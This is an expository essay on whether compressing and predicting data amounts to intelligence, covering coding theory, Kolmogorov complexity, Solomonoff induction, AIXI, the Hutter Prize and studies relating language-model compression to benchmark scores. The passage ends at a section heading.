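# Whether compressing and predicting data amounts to intelligence: building a model versus running one

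## What it means to build a model, run it and score it

A model is a description or procedure that assigns probabilities to data or predicts what comes next. Examples include a law of planetary motion, a weather simulation and the large language model behind a chatbot, which takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow. Systems first trained only to predict the next token can now hold conversations and write software. Whether that makes them intelligent depends on what intelligence is, and people disagree about that.

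Most of the dispute is between four positions. The compression view is that intelligence is the ability to compress and predict data, or at least that this ability is the right measure of intelligence. The building view is that intelligence lies in constructing models, and that running a finished model is mechanical. The performance view is that only what a system can achieve over many tasks matters, regardless of how it works inside. The deflationary view is that a machine's success at a task may show only that the task never needed intelligence.

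### Finding Kepler's law and using it

In 1596, Johannes Kepler published a model of the solar system in which the five Platonic solids (the cube, the tetrahedron and so on), nested inside spheres, set the spacing of the six planets then known. The model was wrong. Four years later, Kepler visited the astronomer Tycho Brahe near Prague and, according to the American Physical Society, gradually won enough trust to gain access to Brahe's observations, which were far better than the data behind the first model. Kepler published what is now called his third law in 1619, in a treatise on the musical harmonies of the planets.

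By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. If the Earth's year and distance are both set to 1, a planet at distance a has a year of a^1.5. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth, so its year is 1.524^1.5, or about 1.88 Earth years. That is 687.2 days, compared with 686.95 in Kepler's own figures. The fit is worse for Saturn, whose calculated year is 47 days shorter than the 10,759 days in Kepler's table, an error of under half a percent.

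Much of the time between Brahe's data and Kepler's book went into building the model. A pocket calculator can run the model in a fraction of a second, but nobody credits the calculator with the astronomy, which illustrates the building view. Kepler's work fits the compression view equally well, because he found a short description of a table of numbers. An astronomer who has the law can write down the distances and then, instead of the full column of years, only the small amounts by which each year departs from the law. Measuring how much shorter this makes the table requires a way of counting its length.

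### The price of a surprise

Suppose a commuter logs one train for 80 days, finds it late on 10 of them, and wants to send the log to a friend in as few bits (0s and 1s) as possible. If they treat "late" and "on time" as equally likely, they need one bit a day, or 80 in all. If they instead agree beforehand on a model that gives "on time" a probability of 7/8, each outcome takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. An on-time day takes about 0.193 bits and a late day exactly 3, so the whole log takes 70 × 0.193 + 10 × 3, or about 43.5 bits.

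In text, each item depends on the ones before it, but the rule is the same. The code length of a sequence is

L(x₁ … xₙ) = −log₂ P(x₁) − log₂ P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

where P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the model gave to the second item once it had the first. Probabilities multiply and logarithms add, so the sum is just −log₂ of the probability of the whole sequence.

The logarithm comes from counting, as Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. There are only two binary strings of length one and four of length two, so few outcomes can have short codes. Few can have high probabilities either, since at most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more, and at most four can have 1/4 or more. For any set of probabilities, there is a code whose lengths are −log₂ of those probabilities, rounded up. Conversely, any code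 in which no codeword is the beginning of another defines a set of probabilities in the same way.

Nobody can send 0.19 of a bit, and rounding up to a whole bit each day would undo the compression in the train example. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this by encoding the whole log as a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The sender splits the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the model's probabilities, so "on time" gets the stretch from 0 to 0.875 and "late" gets the rest. If the first day was on time, the sender keeps the first stretch and splits it in the same proportions. If the second day was late, the stretch from about 0.766 to 0.875 remains. The sender then picks the number in that stretch with the fewest binary digits, which here is 0.1101, or 13/16. The friend, who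 has the same model, makes the same splits and checks at each step which stretch contains the number. Likely days narrow the interval only slightly, while unlikely days narrow it sharply, and a number in a narrower interval takes more digits to specify.

Those two days took four bits, compared with a theoretical 3.2. The excess occurs only once per message, whatever the message's length. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) give an upper limit of 2 bits for it in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*.

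The average code length per symbol is the model's cross-entropy. For the train it is 43.5/80, or 0.54 bits a day. Cross-entropy rises sharply when a model is confident and wrong. A model that gave "on time" a probability of 999 in 1,000 would need almost 10 bits for every late day and nearly 100 for the whole log, which is worse than having no model. Cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the source, and it equals that entropy only if the model's probabilities match the source's. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English texts, and from their guesses he estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

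Cross-entropy is also what developers minimise when they train a language model on text. As Delétang and colleagues point out, the usual training method therefore already optimises for maximum compression. Engineers can calculate a model's compression rate from its training loss without writing the encoder.

A compressor can also serve as a predictor. Adding a candidate next letter to the text increases the size of the compressed output, and that increase gives the letter's implied probability. If the output grows by 3 bits, the probability is 2⁻³, or 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this method to generate new data with gzip, a common file compressor. Predictors made this way tend to be poor, though, and Mazor and colleagues found a reason.

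Their theorem makes prediction and compression equivalent, to within 2 bits, when the compressor is monotone, meaning that files in alphabetical order get codes in alphabetical order. Arithmetic coding guarantees this. Without that condition the equivalence fails, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which most cryptographers believe exist). For example, suppose a file consists of a long random-looking string followed by the short key from which a program generated it. A compressor can keep only the key, because the receiver can regenerate the string. A predictor that works from left to right meets the string before the key, so it does no better than chance on each bit of the string. Prediction and compression are therefore equivalent only for a particular class of compressors. That class includes every compressor that runs a language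 model through arithmetic coding, which is the case that matters most for this dispute, but not everything that compresses well must also predict well.

### Modelling is the hard half

*Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2010) describes compression as modelling plus coding, and coding as a solved problem. The digits of π show how much depends on the model. A model that treats them as random needs 3.32 bits per digit, or about 415,000 bytes for a million digits, and no coder can do better with that model. Yet programs as short as 52 bytes can print π, and the whole saving comes from recognising what the digits are. Modelling can't be solved the way arithmetic coding solved coding, because no general procedure finds the shortest program that produces a given piece of data (the length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity).

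The same arithmetic coder can be used with a good model or a bad one, so if a compressor deserves to be called intelligent, it must be because of the modelling, not the coding.

### The model has to be paid for

The 43.5 bits for the train log are enough only if the friend already has the figure 7/8. Otherwise the commuter has to send it too, most simply by stating how many of the 80 days were late. That is a number from 0 to 80, and picking one of 81 possibilities takes log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits. The total is then 49.8 bits, still far fewer than 80. For a log of only 8 days with one late, the days take 4.3 bits and the count takes 3.2, so the total of 7.5 is barely less than the 8 bits needed without a model.

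Grünwald calls this a two-part code. The first part describes the hypothesis, and the second encodes the data using that hypothesis. The best hypothesis minimizes the total length of the two parts. This guards against overfitting, because a curve that wiggles through every data point makes the second part very short but the first part very long.

The number of bits needed to describe the model depends on the coding scheme. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2016) recommends a scheme that uses fewer bits. Once the friend knows that the train was late on 10 of the 80 days, only about 1.6 trillion logs remain possible, and the commuter can send the number of the right one in 40.6 bits. Another scheme sends no count. Both parties start at even odds and revise their forecast every day, putting the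 chance of an on-time train at (on-time days so far + 1) / (days so far + 2). This takes exactly as many bits in total as sending the count and then the log's number.

| How the commuter sends the log | 80 days, 10 late | 8 days, 1 late |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds every day | 80 bits | 8 bits |
| Count of late days, then each day at that rate | 49.8 | 7.5 |
| Count of late days, then the number of the right log | 46.9 | 6.2 |
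| Even odds at first, forecast revised daily | 46.9 | 6.2 |

Even with the better schemes, eight days of trains save less than 2 bits.

By a crude count, Kepler's law takes more bits to write down than it saves on the five planets, other than the Earth, that were known in his time. Writing a planet's year to the nearest day, as a number up to 11,000, takes about 13.4 bits. Writing how far the year differs from the law's figure, within 50 days either way, takes about 6.7. The law therefore saves about 34 bits over the five planets, while typing "T=a^1.5" on a computer takes 56. It makes up the difference only when it is also applied to bodies discovered later, such as Uranus and Neptune.

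Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. When they added the model's parameters, at 2 bytes each, the total came to about 14 times the size of the original file. The same parameters could be used to compress any other text, so it is arguably odd to count them all against one gigabyte. But leaving them out would allow cheating. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney (2006) counts the size of the decompressor because otherwise a contestant could hide a copy of the file inside it and "compress" the data to nothing.

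*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the daily-forecast scheme for neural networks. A sender transmits the labels for a set of images that both sides already have. The two agree on the network's design, its starting parameters and the training procedure. The sender encodes the first batch of labels with the untrained network, trains on that batch, encodes the second batch with the improved network, and continues this way, alternating between running the model and building it. The receiver decodes each batch and repeats the training, ending with both the labels and the trained network without being sent any parameters. The early batches take extra bits because the network's predictions are still poor. Yang and colleagues measure the information in the model as the number of bits used beyond what the finished network would have needed.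 On two standard image collections, this figure had a correlation above 0.9 with the networks' error on new images.

### Exact copies and good-enough ones

All the code lengths so far are for lossless compression, which lets the receiver recover the data exactly. Lossy compression discards whatever seems unimportant, as JPEG does with colour detail too fine for the eye to see. Kepler's law alone is a lossy record of the planets' years, since its figure for Saturn is off by 47 days. The law plus a list of corrections is lossless.

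People are very good at lossy compression but hopeless at lossless compression. A reader can retell the ideas on a page but cannot recite it from memory. Mahoney gives two decent reasons for still using lossless compression to measure intelligence. Scoring lossy compression would require someone to judge whether each copy was good enough, which is slow and subjective. Text also contains little to discard. If an idea has 1,000 possible wordings, ignoring the choice among them saves log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. People cannot compress losslessly because the sender and receiver must compute identical probabilities, and no two people would, nor would one person on two different days.

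### Training a language model and using it

Developers usually build a language model and run it at separate times. They build it by training, in which a procedure goes through an enormous body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters, or weights, to lower the cross-entropy. Further training turns the result into a usable assistant, and then the developers freeze the weights. When the model runs, it receives a text and computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks one (usually by a weighted random draw), appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The weights stay the same throughout a conversation, while the input text and the internal calculations that depend on it change.

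Engineers choose whether to freeze a model, and some systems run without freezing it. PAQ, a family of file compressors, adjusts its model with every bit it processes. Laura, Masi and Argerich (2017) used PAQ to generate text in *From Imitation to Prediction, Data Compression vs Recurrent Neural Networks*. They had to turn off these adjustments, because otherwise the compressor would have kept learning from its own random output. This froze the model in the state the last pages had left it in. When those pages were the index at the back of a Bible, it generated poor imitations of scripture, and the results improved remarkably once they removed the index.

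A language model with frozen weights can often do an unfamiliar task correctly after being shown a few examples, which researchers call in-context learning. Much of the disagreement between the building view and its critics is over whether this is a small act of building a model or only an elaborate way of running one. François Chollet, the AI researcher most closely associated with the building view, argues in the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* that it is only running, because the model retrieves and reapplies functions it memorised during training. That would mean all the building was finished before anyone used the model.

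## The argument that intelligence is compression

Chollet's objection concerns where a language model gets its answers. The argument for the compression view starts from what an agent needs in order to act well. Its best-known defender is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who funds a contest to compress part of Wikipedia. In the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of answers to common questions, Hutter reasons roughly as follows:

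1. Intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. To achieve goals, an agent has to predict what will happen, including what its own actions will lead to.
3. The best predictions come from the shortest description of what the agent has observed so far.
4. So the better an agent compresses its observations, the more intelligent it is.

Premise 1 is the performance view's definition of intelligence, so Hutter starts from a rival position and tries to show that compression produces the performance.

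The claim that acting well requires prediction is mostly right. An agent that can't tell what its actions will lead to can succeed only by luck or reflex, though reflexes can take it quite far. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) give the example of Achilles, who wins fights mainly through strength, speed and muscle memory, with a mental model of combat playing a small part at most. A bigger problem for the argument is that even if every capable agent has to predict, the better of two predictors could still be the less capable agent, just as a car needs fuel but doesn't go faster with more in its tank.

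Premise 3 has a theorem behind it, which depends on two ideas from the 1960s.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. Most strings have a complexity close to their own length, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. No compressor can shorten more than about 0.4% of all files of a given length by a byte or more. Compressors work on real files only because real files have regularities and the designers correctly guessed which kinds.

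K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. If a string has a short program in Python, it also has a program in C that is longer by at most the length of a Python interpreter written in C, and that length is the same for every string.

No program can calculate K(x) for every x. Mahoney gives the standard proof. If someone had such a program, they could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. The second program would itself take fewer than 10,000 bits (if not, a larger number will do). It would therefore print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. People can find shorter and shorter programs for a file, but in general they can't tell whether they have found the shortest.

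Ray Solomonoff turned short programs into a method of prediction. Imagine choosing a computer's program by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular program n bits long then comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Solomonoff's probability for a string is the chance that the computer's output begins with that string:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Suppose the data so far is 010101, and only two programs fit. One takes 10 bits and repeats "01" forever, and the other takes 18 bits and prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁸, or 256, times the weight of the longer, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 256/257, or 99.6%. If the next symbol is 1, the shorter program no longer fits, and the longer one has all the weight.

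This method, called Solomonoff induction, does nearly as well as any predictor that a computer can run. Call the rival predictor μ, and suppose that μ and an arithmetic decoder together take k bits to write down. Put them at the front of a program, followed by the string x as compressed using μ, which takes at most −log₂ μ(x) + 2 bits. That program prints x, so it is one of the programs that M(x) adds up. Its weight alone makes M(x) at least 2^−(k+2) times μ(x). In code lengths, this means

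−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + k + 2

Solomonoff's predictor therefore never falls more than k + 2 bits behind μ, no matter how much data arrives. If μ takes 1,000 bits to write down, the total gap over a billion characters is at most about 1,000 bits. The same holds for every computable predictor, including those nobody has thought of.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, because that would require knowing what every possible program will print. The theorem is also weaker than premise 3, because it concerns an ideal predictor that averages over all programs, giving the most weight to short ones. It does not establish that, of two real compressors, the one that makes smaller files predicts better, and in the hidden-key example from Mazor and colleagues, it doesn't. For compressors that use a model's predictions with arithmetic coding, smaller files do mean better predictions, at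 least of the data in the file.

### A formula that scores reward

Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with planning in AIXI, a theoretical agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, weights each by 2 to the minus its length, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Mahoney describes Hutter's result as a proof that optimal behaviour is equivalent to compressing one's observations. But AIXI must also search through possible actions, and that search is enormous. A version that considers only environments of limited running time t and size l takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, and 2^l is about 10³⁰ when l is 100.

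In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn premise 1 into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with 20 bits about one in a million.

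The Legg-Hutter measure scores agents on reward, not compression. It uses the Kolmogorov complexity of each environment only to set that environment's weight. An agent that compressed nothing would get the same score as AIXI if it took the same actions. The measure therefore belongs to the performance view, although researchers often cite it in support of the compression view. A defender of the compression view can reply that only agents that compress well will ever score highly. That may be true, but it is a claim about which agents succeed, and it needs premises 2 and 3, as the original argument does.

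### Roses are ___

Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) makes the argument for language only. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney pointed out that answering "What are roses?" takes much the same knowledge as guessing the next word of "Roses are". With the probability of every string of text, a program could answer any question, because the probability of an answer given a question is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the question alone.

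Mahoney also argued that perfect compression is harder than passing the test. Suppose that when people hear "What colour are roses?", 70% say red, 20% pink and 10% white, and that the judge knows this. The judge's average surprise at a human answer is about 1.16 bits. A machine that always says "red" surprises the judge by only 0.51 bits, so on this question it seems more human than a real person does. The same machine would be useless as a compressor, because it gives "pink" a probability of zero, which makes the code for that answer infinitely long. Optimal compression requires the machine's probabilities to match people's exactly, but a machine can win the imitation game without that match.

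The argument assumes that people share one set of probabilities, which they don't. Mahoney answers that this variation makes the machine's job easier, because judges expect people to differ.

Compression is attractive as a practical test because it is quick and repeatable, gives a number, and needs no judges. In 1999, Mahoney ran seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and a Thomas Hardy novel, with the text reduced to 26 letters and the space. The best program needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice* and 1.94 for Hardy, while experiments with human guessers had put the entropy of English at 1.3 or less. Mahoney also scrambled the texts by swapping phrases, whole words, or letters within words. Scrambling reduced compression more for the better programs, which suggests that they had been using the grammar and meaning it destroyed.

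Hutter makes the same point on the Hutter Prize page with a Wikipedia passage on markup languages in which he blanked out twelve words. Someone who knows no English can guess from patterns that the last two blanks are "HTML" and "XML", because those words appeared together earlier. Another blank is the number of types in a list, so filling it requires counting, and several others require expert knowledge. The more a reader understands, the more words Hutter can delete without losing information.

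Later developments in AI have supported this argument. Lowering the cross-entropy of text, which is the same as compressing it, turned out to be the main step in building machines that hold conversations, although developers add further training afterwards. Researchers have separately tried to measure how closely compression and ability go together across models.

### Paying for the program

Hutter launched the Hutter Prize in 2006 with a 100-megabyte extract of Wikipedia. In 2020 he raised the size to a gigabyte (a file called enwik9) and the fund to €500,000. An entrant submits a compressor and a self-extracting archive that reproduces the file exactly, and the score is the combined size of the two. Each program can run for about 50 hours on one ordinary processor core, using up to 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics chips (GPUs). An entry that makes the total x% smaller than the previous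 record wins x% of the fund, if x is at least 1.

At the end of June 2026, the record on the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page was 110,793,128 bytes. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with fx2-cmix, which earned them €7,950. The compressor accounts for only 441,463 of those bytes, according to Orav and Knoll's *fx2-cmix*. A newer submission, *cmix-obias*, descends from the same program and includes a small component trained in advance, whose weights take up 23,002 bytes.

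Counting the decompressor stops entrants from hiding the file inside it, which Mahoney's benchmark also guards against. Hutter counts the compressor as well because the prize is meant to reward both building a model and running one. He writes, "The compressor learns, the decompressor predicts". If only the archive mattered, an entrant could work out its contents by hand, or on a supercomputer, and submit the result. The contest would then test only the running of a model.

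The record works out at 0.89 bits per character, below Mahoney's estimate for English text of about 1.25 bits, which includes a quarter of a bit for punctuation and capitals. The comparison favors the program, because about a quarter of the file is tables, links and other markup, which is easier to predict than prose. Even so, fx2-cmix seems very unlikely to fool a judge for long. Either the human figure for this file is much lower than anyone has measured, or a program can compress text almost as well as people can without much of what makes people intelligent.

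*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, accepts the reasoning behind the prize but argues that counting program size in the score has made the contest irrelevant. Modern AI improves by training huge models on vast amounts of text. Suppose one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves a hundredth of a bit on every byte it compresses. The savings exceed the extra size only after about 800 terabytes of text, and the contest uses one gigabyte. Under the prize's rules, a model like GPT-5 would score as "stupider than a cat". The essay argues that the contest has missed the main line of progress, since it has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years.

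The essay proposes replacing the size charge with a different defence against cheating. Entrants would train a system on a public snapshot of Wikipedia and submit it to the organisers, who would run it on a fixed amount of computing power to predict the next month's or year's edits to Wikipedia. Entrants couldn't hide those edits in their programs because the edits wouldn't exist yet. Entrants would also receive the current champion's predictions for free and score only for what they added, so they wouldn't need to use computing power to reproduce those predictions.

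This would make a better contest for today's models, but it would measure something different. If size didn't count, the score would no longer be the length of a complete description of the data, which was its link to Kolmogorov complexity. A system that knew a lot because of a billion dollars of training would rank above one that learned quickly from very little data. An entrant could also win by copying the champion and fixing one kind of mistake, without being nearly as capable on its own.

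Large neural networks can also avoid adding their full size to the total by learning during compression. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed the same gigabyte to 105,388,353 bytes, about 5% below the prize record, using a network with 163 million parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters would take up about three times as much space as the compressed file. The archive leaves them out because the decompressor repeats the training, as in the scheme that Yang and colleagues describe. It includes only the weights of a smaller starting network, compressed to 4.33 megabytes. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that compression and decompression each take about a week on two Nvidia GPUs, which the prize's rules forbid. Mahoney's own benchmark has looser rules, and tufazip ranked second on it when He submitted the program in September.

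### Choosing the language to suit the answer

Kolmogorov complexity is defined only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which a single letter prints all of enwik9, making the file's complexity 8 bits. The Hutter Prize avoids this by accepting only ordinary Windows and Linux programs. The choice is arbitrary, but nobody designed those systems around enwik9. For a gigabyte of text, any reasonable language will give roughly the same answer. For something as small as Kepler's table of planets, where the law saved about 34 bits and took 56 bits to write, the choice of language determines whether the law compresses the table at all.

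In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the problem is worse for agents than for predictors. A bad choice of language can give most of the weight to an environment in which any departure from some fixed behaviour leads to zero reward forever. AIXI, built on that language, would never depart from the behaviour, and because an agent sees only the results of what it does, it would never find out that the belief was false. A predictor with an equally bad starting point recovers, because the data arrives whatever it predicts, and the bound above limits its total loss.

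Leike and Hutter concluded that, for any computable agent, some language gives it a score close to the maximum on the Legg-Hutter measure, while other languages give AIXI a score close to the minimum. The usual reply is to insist on a "natural" language, but no one has found a way to pick one without relying on judgement. The objection only slightly weakens premise 3, which is about prediction, but it is serious for anyone who wants to measure an agent's intelligence with a single number.

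### A predictor that can be outwitted

In 2006, Legg proved that powerful predictors have to be complicated. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program plus an instruction to flip its output will generate this sequence, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. This holds even for programs that learn from the sequence as it arrives, because each bit is the opposite of what the program predicts after learning from the earlier bits.

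Hardly any real data is constructed to defeat its predictor like this, so the proof doesn't prevent a short program from doing well on Wikipedia. The proof is also compatible with the compression view, which favors a short total description of the data and allows a large predictor if it shortens the encoding of the data by more than its own length. The proof does rule out a compact, computable version of Solomonoff's method that would predict anything. It also gives some theoretical support to the complaint about the Hutter Prize, because a program small enough to win on one gigabyte may be too small to be a powerful predictor in general.

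### Typos, tags and murderers

One objection to using lossless compression is that it rewards irrelevant detail, since the compressor has to reproduce every spelling mistake. Hutter replies that nobody can compress true noise, so it adds about the same amount to every entrant's compressed file and doesn't change the ranking. Any lossy compressor can also enter the contest by adding a list of corrections. Some apparent noise may also contain useful information. Typists on some national keyboards tend to swap y and z, and if those swaps are more common in particular kinds of article, a compressor that finds the connection has learned something about the world.

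This deals with noise but not with triviality, because a code length counts every saved bit equally. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gives the example of a detective story, where predicting the murderer's name requires working out the plot. Predicting that name may save a compressor a few bits, but so may a slightly better guess about where a closing tag goes. The prize's rules allow programs tuned to this one file, even ones that fail on every other input. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, raises the possibility that recent entries are overfitted to it. Hutter expects the big gains to come from programs that learn rules from the text instead of having them written in. Yet the awards for the gigabyte file so far have been for improvements of 1% to 1.6%.

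### Kepler and the stenographer

Compression also depends on someone choosing what to describe. Kepler's third law compresses a table of the planets' orbital periods and average distances from the Sun, but Brahe had recorded positions in the sky, and converting those into distances already required a model of the solar system. Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, object that prediction and compression always rely on earlier structures, such as grammar or the division of the world into objects, and leave their origin unexplained. Solomonoff induction partly answers this, because its programs include every computable way of dividing things up, but it still works on a string of symbols that someone else chose to record.

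Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler with a clever stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. Both shorten the record, but only Kepler's version helps anyone understand the planets. The stenographer has found patterns too, but in the notation, so compressing the data doesn't show what someone has understood. The same goes for zip files, which people often cite as compression without understanding. A zip program finds real but very shallow patterns in how strings repeat.

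Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is a "representational shadow" of understanding. On their account, a system understands a domain if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps to predict and compress data about it. The understanding is deeper if the model is simpler, more accurate and covers more ground. They write the trade-off as

L(future data | M) + λ × L(M)

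where L is length in bits, M is the model, and a larger λ means a stronger preference for simple models. If λ is 1 and past data stands in for the future, this is the two-part code used for the train log. Human beings want a small L(M) partly because memory is limited. Queloz and Beckmann add social reasons: an expert has to show their understanding quickly to earn trust, and a teacher has to get it across to students. Neural networks face neither demand, so they tend towards what the paper calls opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to explain.

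A short model can still give poor compression overall. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives using one symbol, ↑, which means "not both". This shrinks the vocabulary to one symbol, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements become unreadable. When the length of the statements is counted along with the vocabulary, as in the formula, the usual connectives come out ahead, which is the right result for everyday reasoning. But for someone studying logic itself, the discovery that one symbol is enough is an advance.

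This position is more careful than the compression view and handles the stenographer case well. But it fits poorly with the building view, because Queloz and Beckmann define understanding as having a model, however one acquired it. A student who learns Kepler's laws in an afternoon understands the orbits about as well as Kepler did, although Kepler built the model. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also connects intelligence with compression, gives more weight to progress in compressing, which is closer to the building view.

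### Knowing the rules of chess

A system could predict perfectly without having any goals. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence into predicting and steering, where steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. Two minds with the same information will make increasingly similar predictions as they improve, because they are predicting the same reality. Their goals do not converge in this way. For example, two equally skilled generals can be fighting for opposite sides.

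Hutter can accept that compression doesn't supply goals. On the compression view, goals come from outside, and an agent's intelligence is how well it would pursue whatever goal it had. Decision theory then specifies how to use the agent's predictions to pursue that goal. This reply accounts for goals, but it understates how hard it is to choose actions. The rules of chess fit on a page, and anyone who knows them can predict exactly what the board will look like after any move. A beginner who knows the rules therefore has a perfect and very short model of the board, but will still lose to a good player because the beginner lacks a way of searching through the possible games.

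A tiny program can also predict who will win from a given chess position, which a defender could say is what a good player really predicts. The program contains the rules and an instruction to try every possible continuation, and it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. Kolmogorov complexity counts a program's length and ignores its running time, so by this measure the program is an excellent description of chess. Hutter goes further, noting that if the universe follows simple computable laws from a simple beginning, a program of a few kilobytes could simulate all of it, find Wikipedia inside and print the file.

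Much of intelligence seems to lie in finding good answers without trying every possibility, and a measure based only on program length leaves that out. Leonid Levin proposed adding one bit to a program's length for every doubling of its running time. Hutter considers this penalty for the prize and finds it far too small, since a program that takes 30 days instead of one second would gain only 21 bits. The contest uses a time limit instead.

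## Whether models that compress better also do better on tasks

Hutter's argument implies that systems that compress better should also be more capable. Researchers can check this with language models, which developers already score on standard sets of problems called benchmarks.

### A text model on photographs and speech

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues tested whether language models could compress data very different from their training text. They gave the models a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, photographs and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Each piece of a photograph was a small greyscale patch with one byte per pixel. The models, with their weights frozen, supplied the probabilities for arithmetic coding, while conventional compression programs compressed each gigabyte as a whole. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

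| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG (an image format) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (an audio format) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

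Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mostly on text, compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4% of the original size, but the ranking is the same. Neither format is the strongest of its kind, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The small network, with 3.2 million parameters, more than doubled the size of the photographs and speech because it made confident but wrong predictions. Chinchilla's predictions generally improved as it got further into each piece, even though its weights never changed, so it was picking up the statistics of pixels and sound from the input.

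The ranking changes completely when the network's size is counted. Chinchilla and the compressed Wikipedia file together are 140 times the size of the original, while the small network still compresses much better than gzip. Delétang and colleagues trained networks of several sizes and found that the best size depends on the amount of data. Beyond that size, extra parameters take up more space than they save.

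Whether better compressors also do better on tasks requires a comparison across many models.

### Thirty-one models on a line

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared compression with task performance in 31 public models from developers including Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They measured compression in bits per character, on text recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. The text consisted of 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million of code from GitHub and 101 million of mathematics papers. They measured intelligence as the performance view does, by average scores on twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, coding and mathematics. Unlike the Hutter Prize, they didn't add a model's size to the size of the compressed text. They gave every model at most 1,900 tokens at a time, because more preceding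 text makes prediction easier.

The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. A typical model's score was about 3 percentage points off the line. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was around −0.95. It was also strong on single benchmarks, at −0.95 for a set of trivia questions and −0.89 for a large collection of exam questions. Two models with unusual architectures followed the same trend.

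The fit between compression and task scores depended on matching the text to the task. It was considerably weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code. When models solved arithmetic problems by writing short programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers gave a better fit than either alone. This suggests that compression reflects how well a model knows a particular kind of material, which isn't quite the general ability the compression view is about.

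Huang and colleagues left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit after a separate check suggested that these models had trained on some of the benchmark questions. That seems reasonable, since the check didn't depend on where the models fell relative to the fitted line. But DeepSeek's coding models also scored well above the line. Huang and colleagues suspected that those models had trained on material resembling the tests, but couldn't confirm it and kept them in.

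### Where the line bends and breaks

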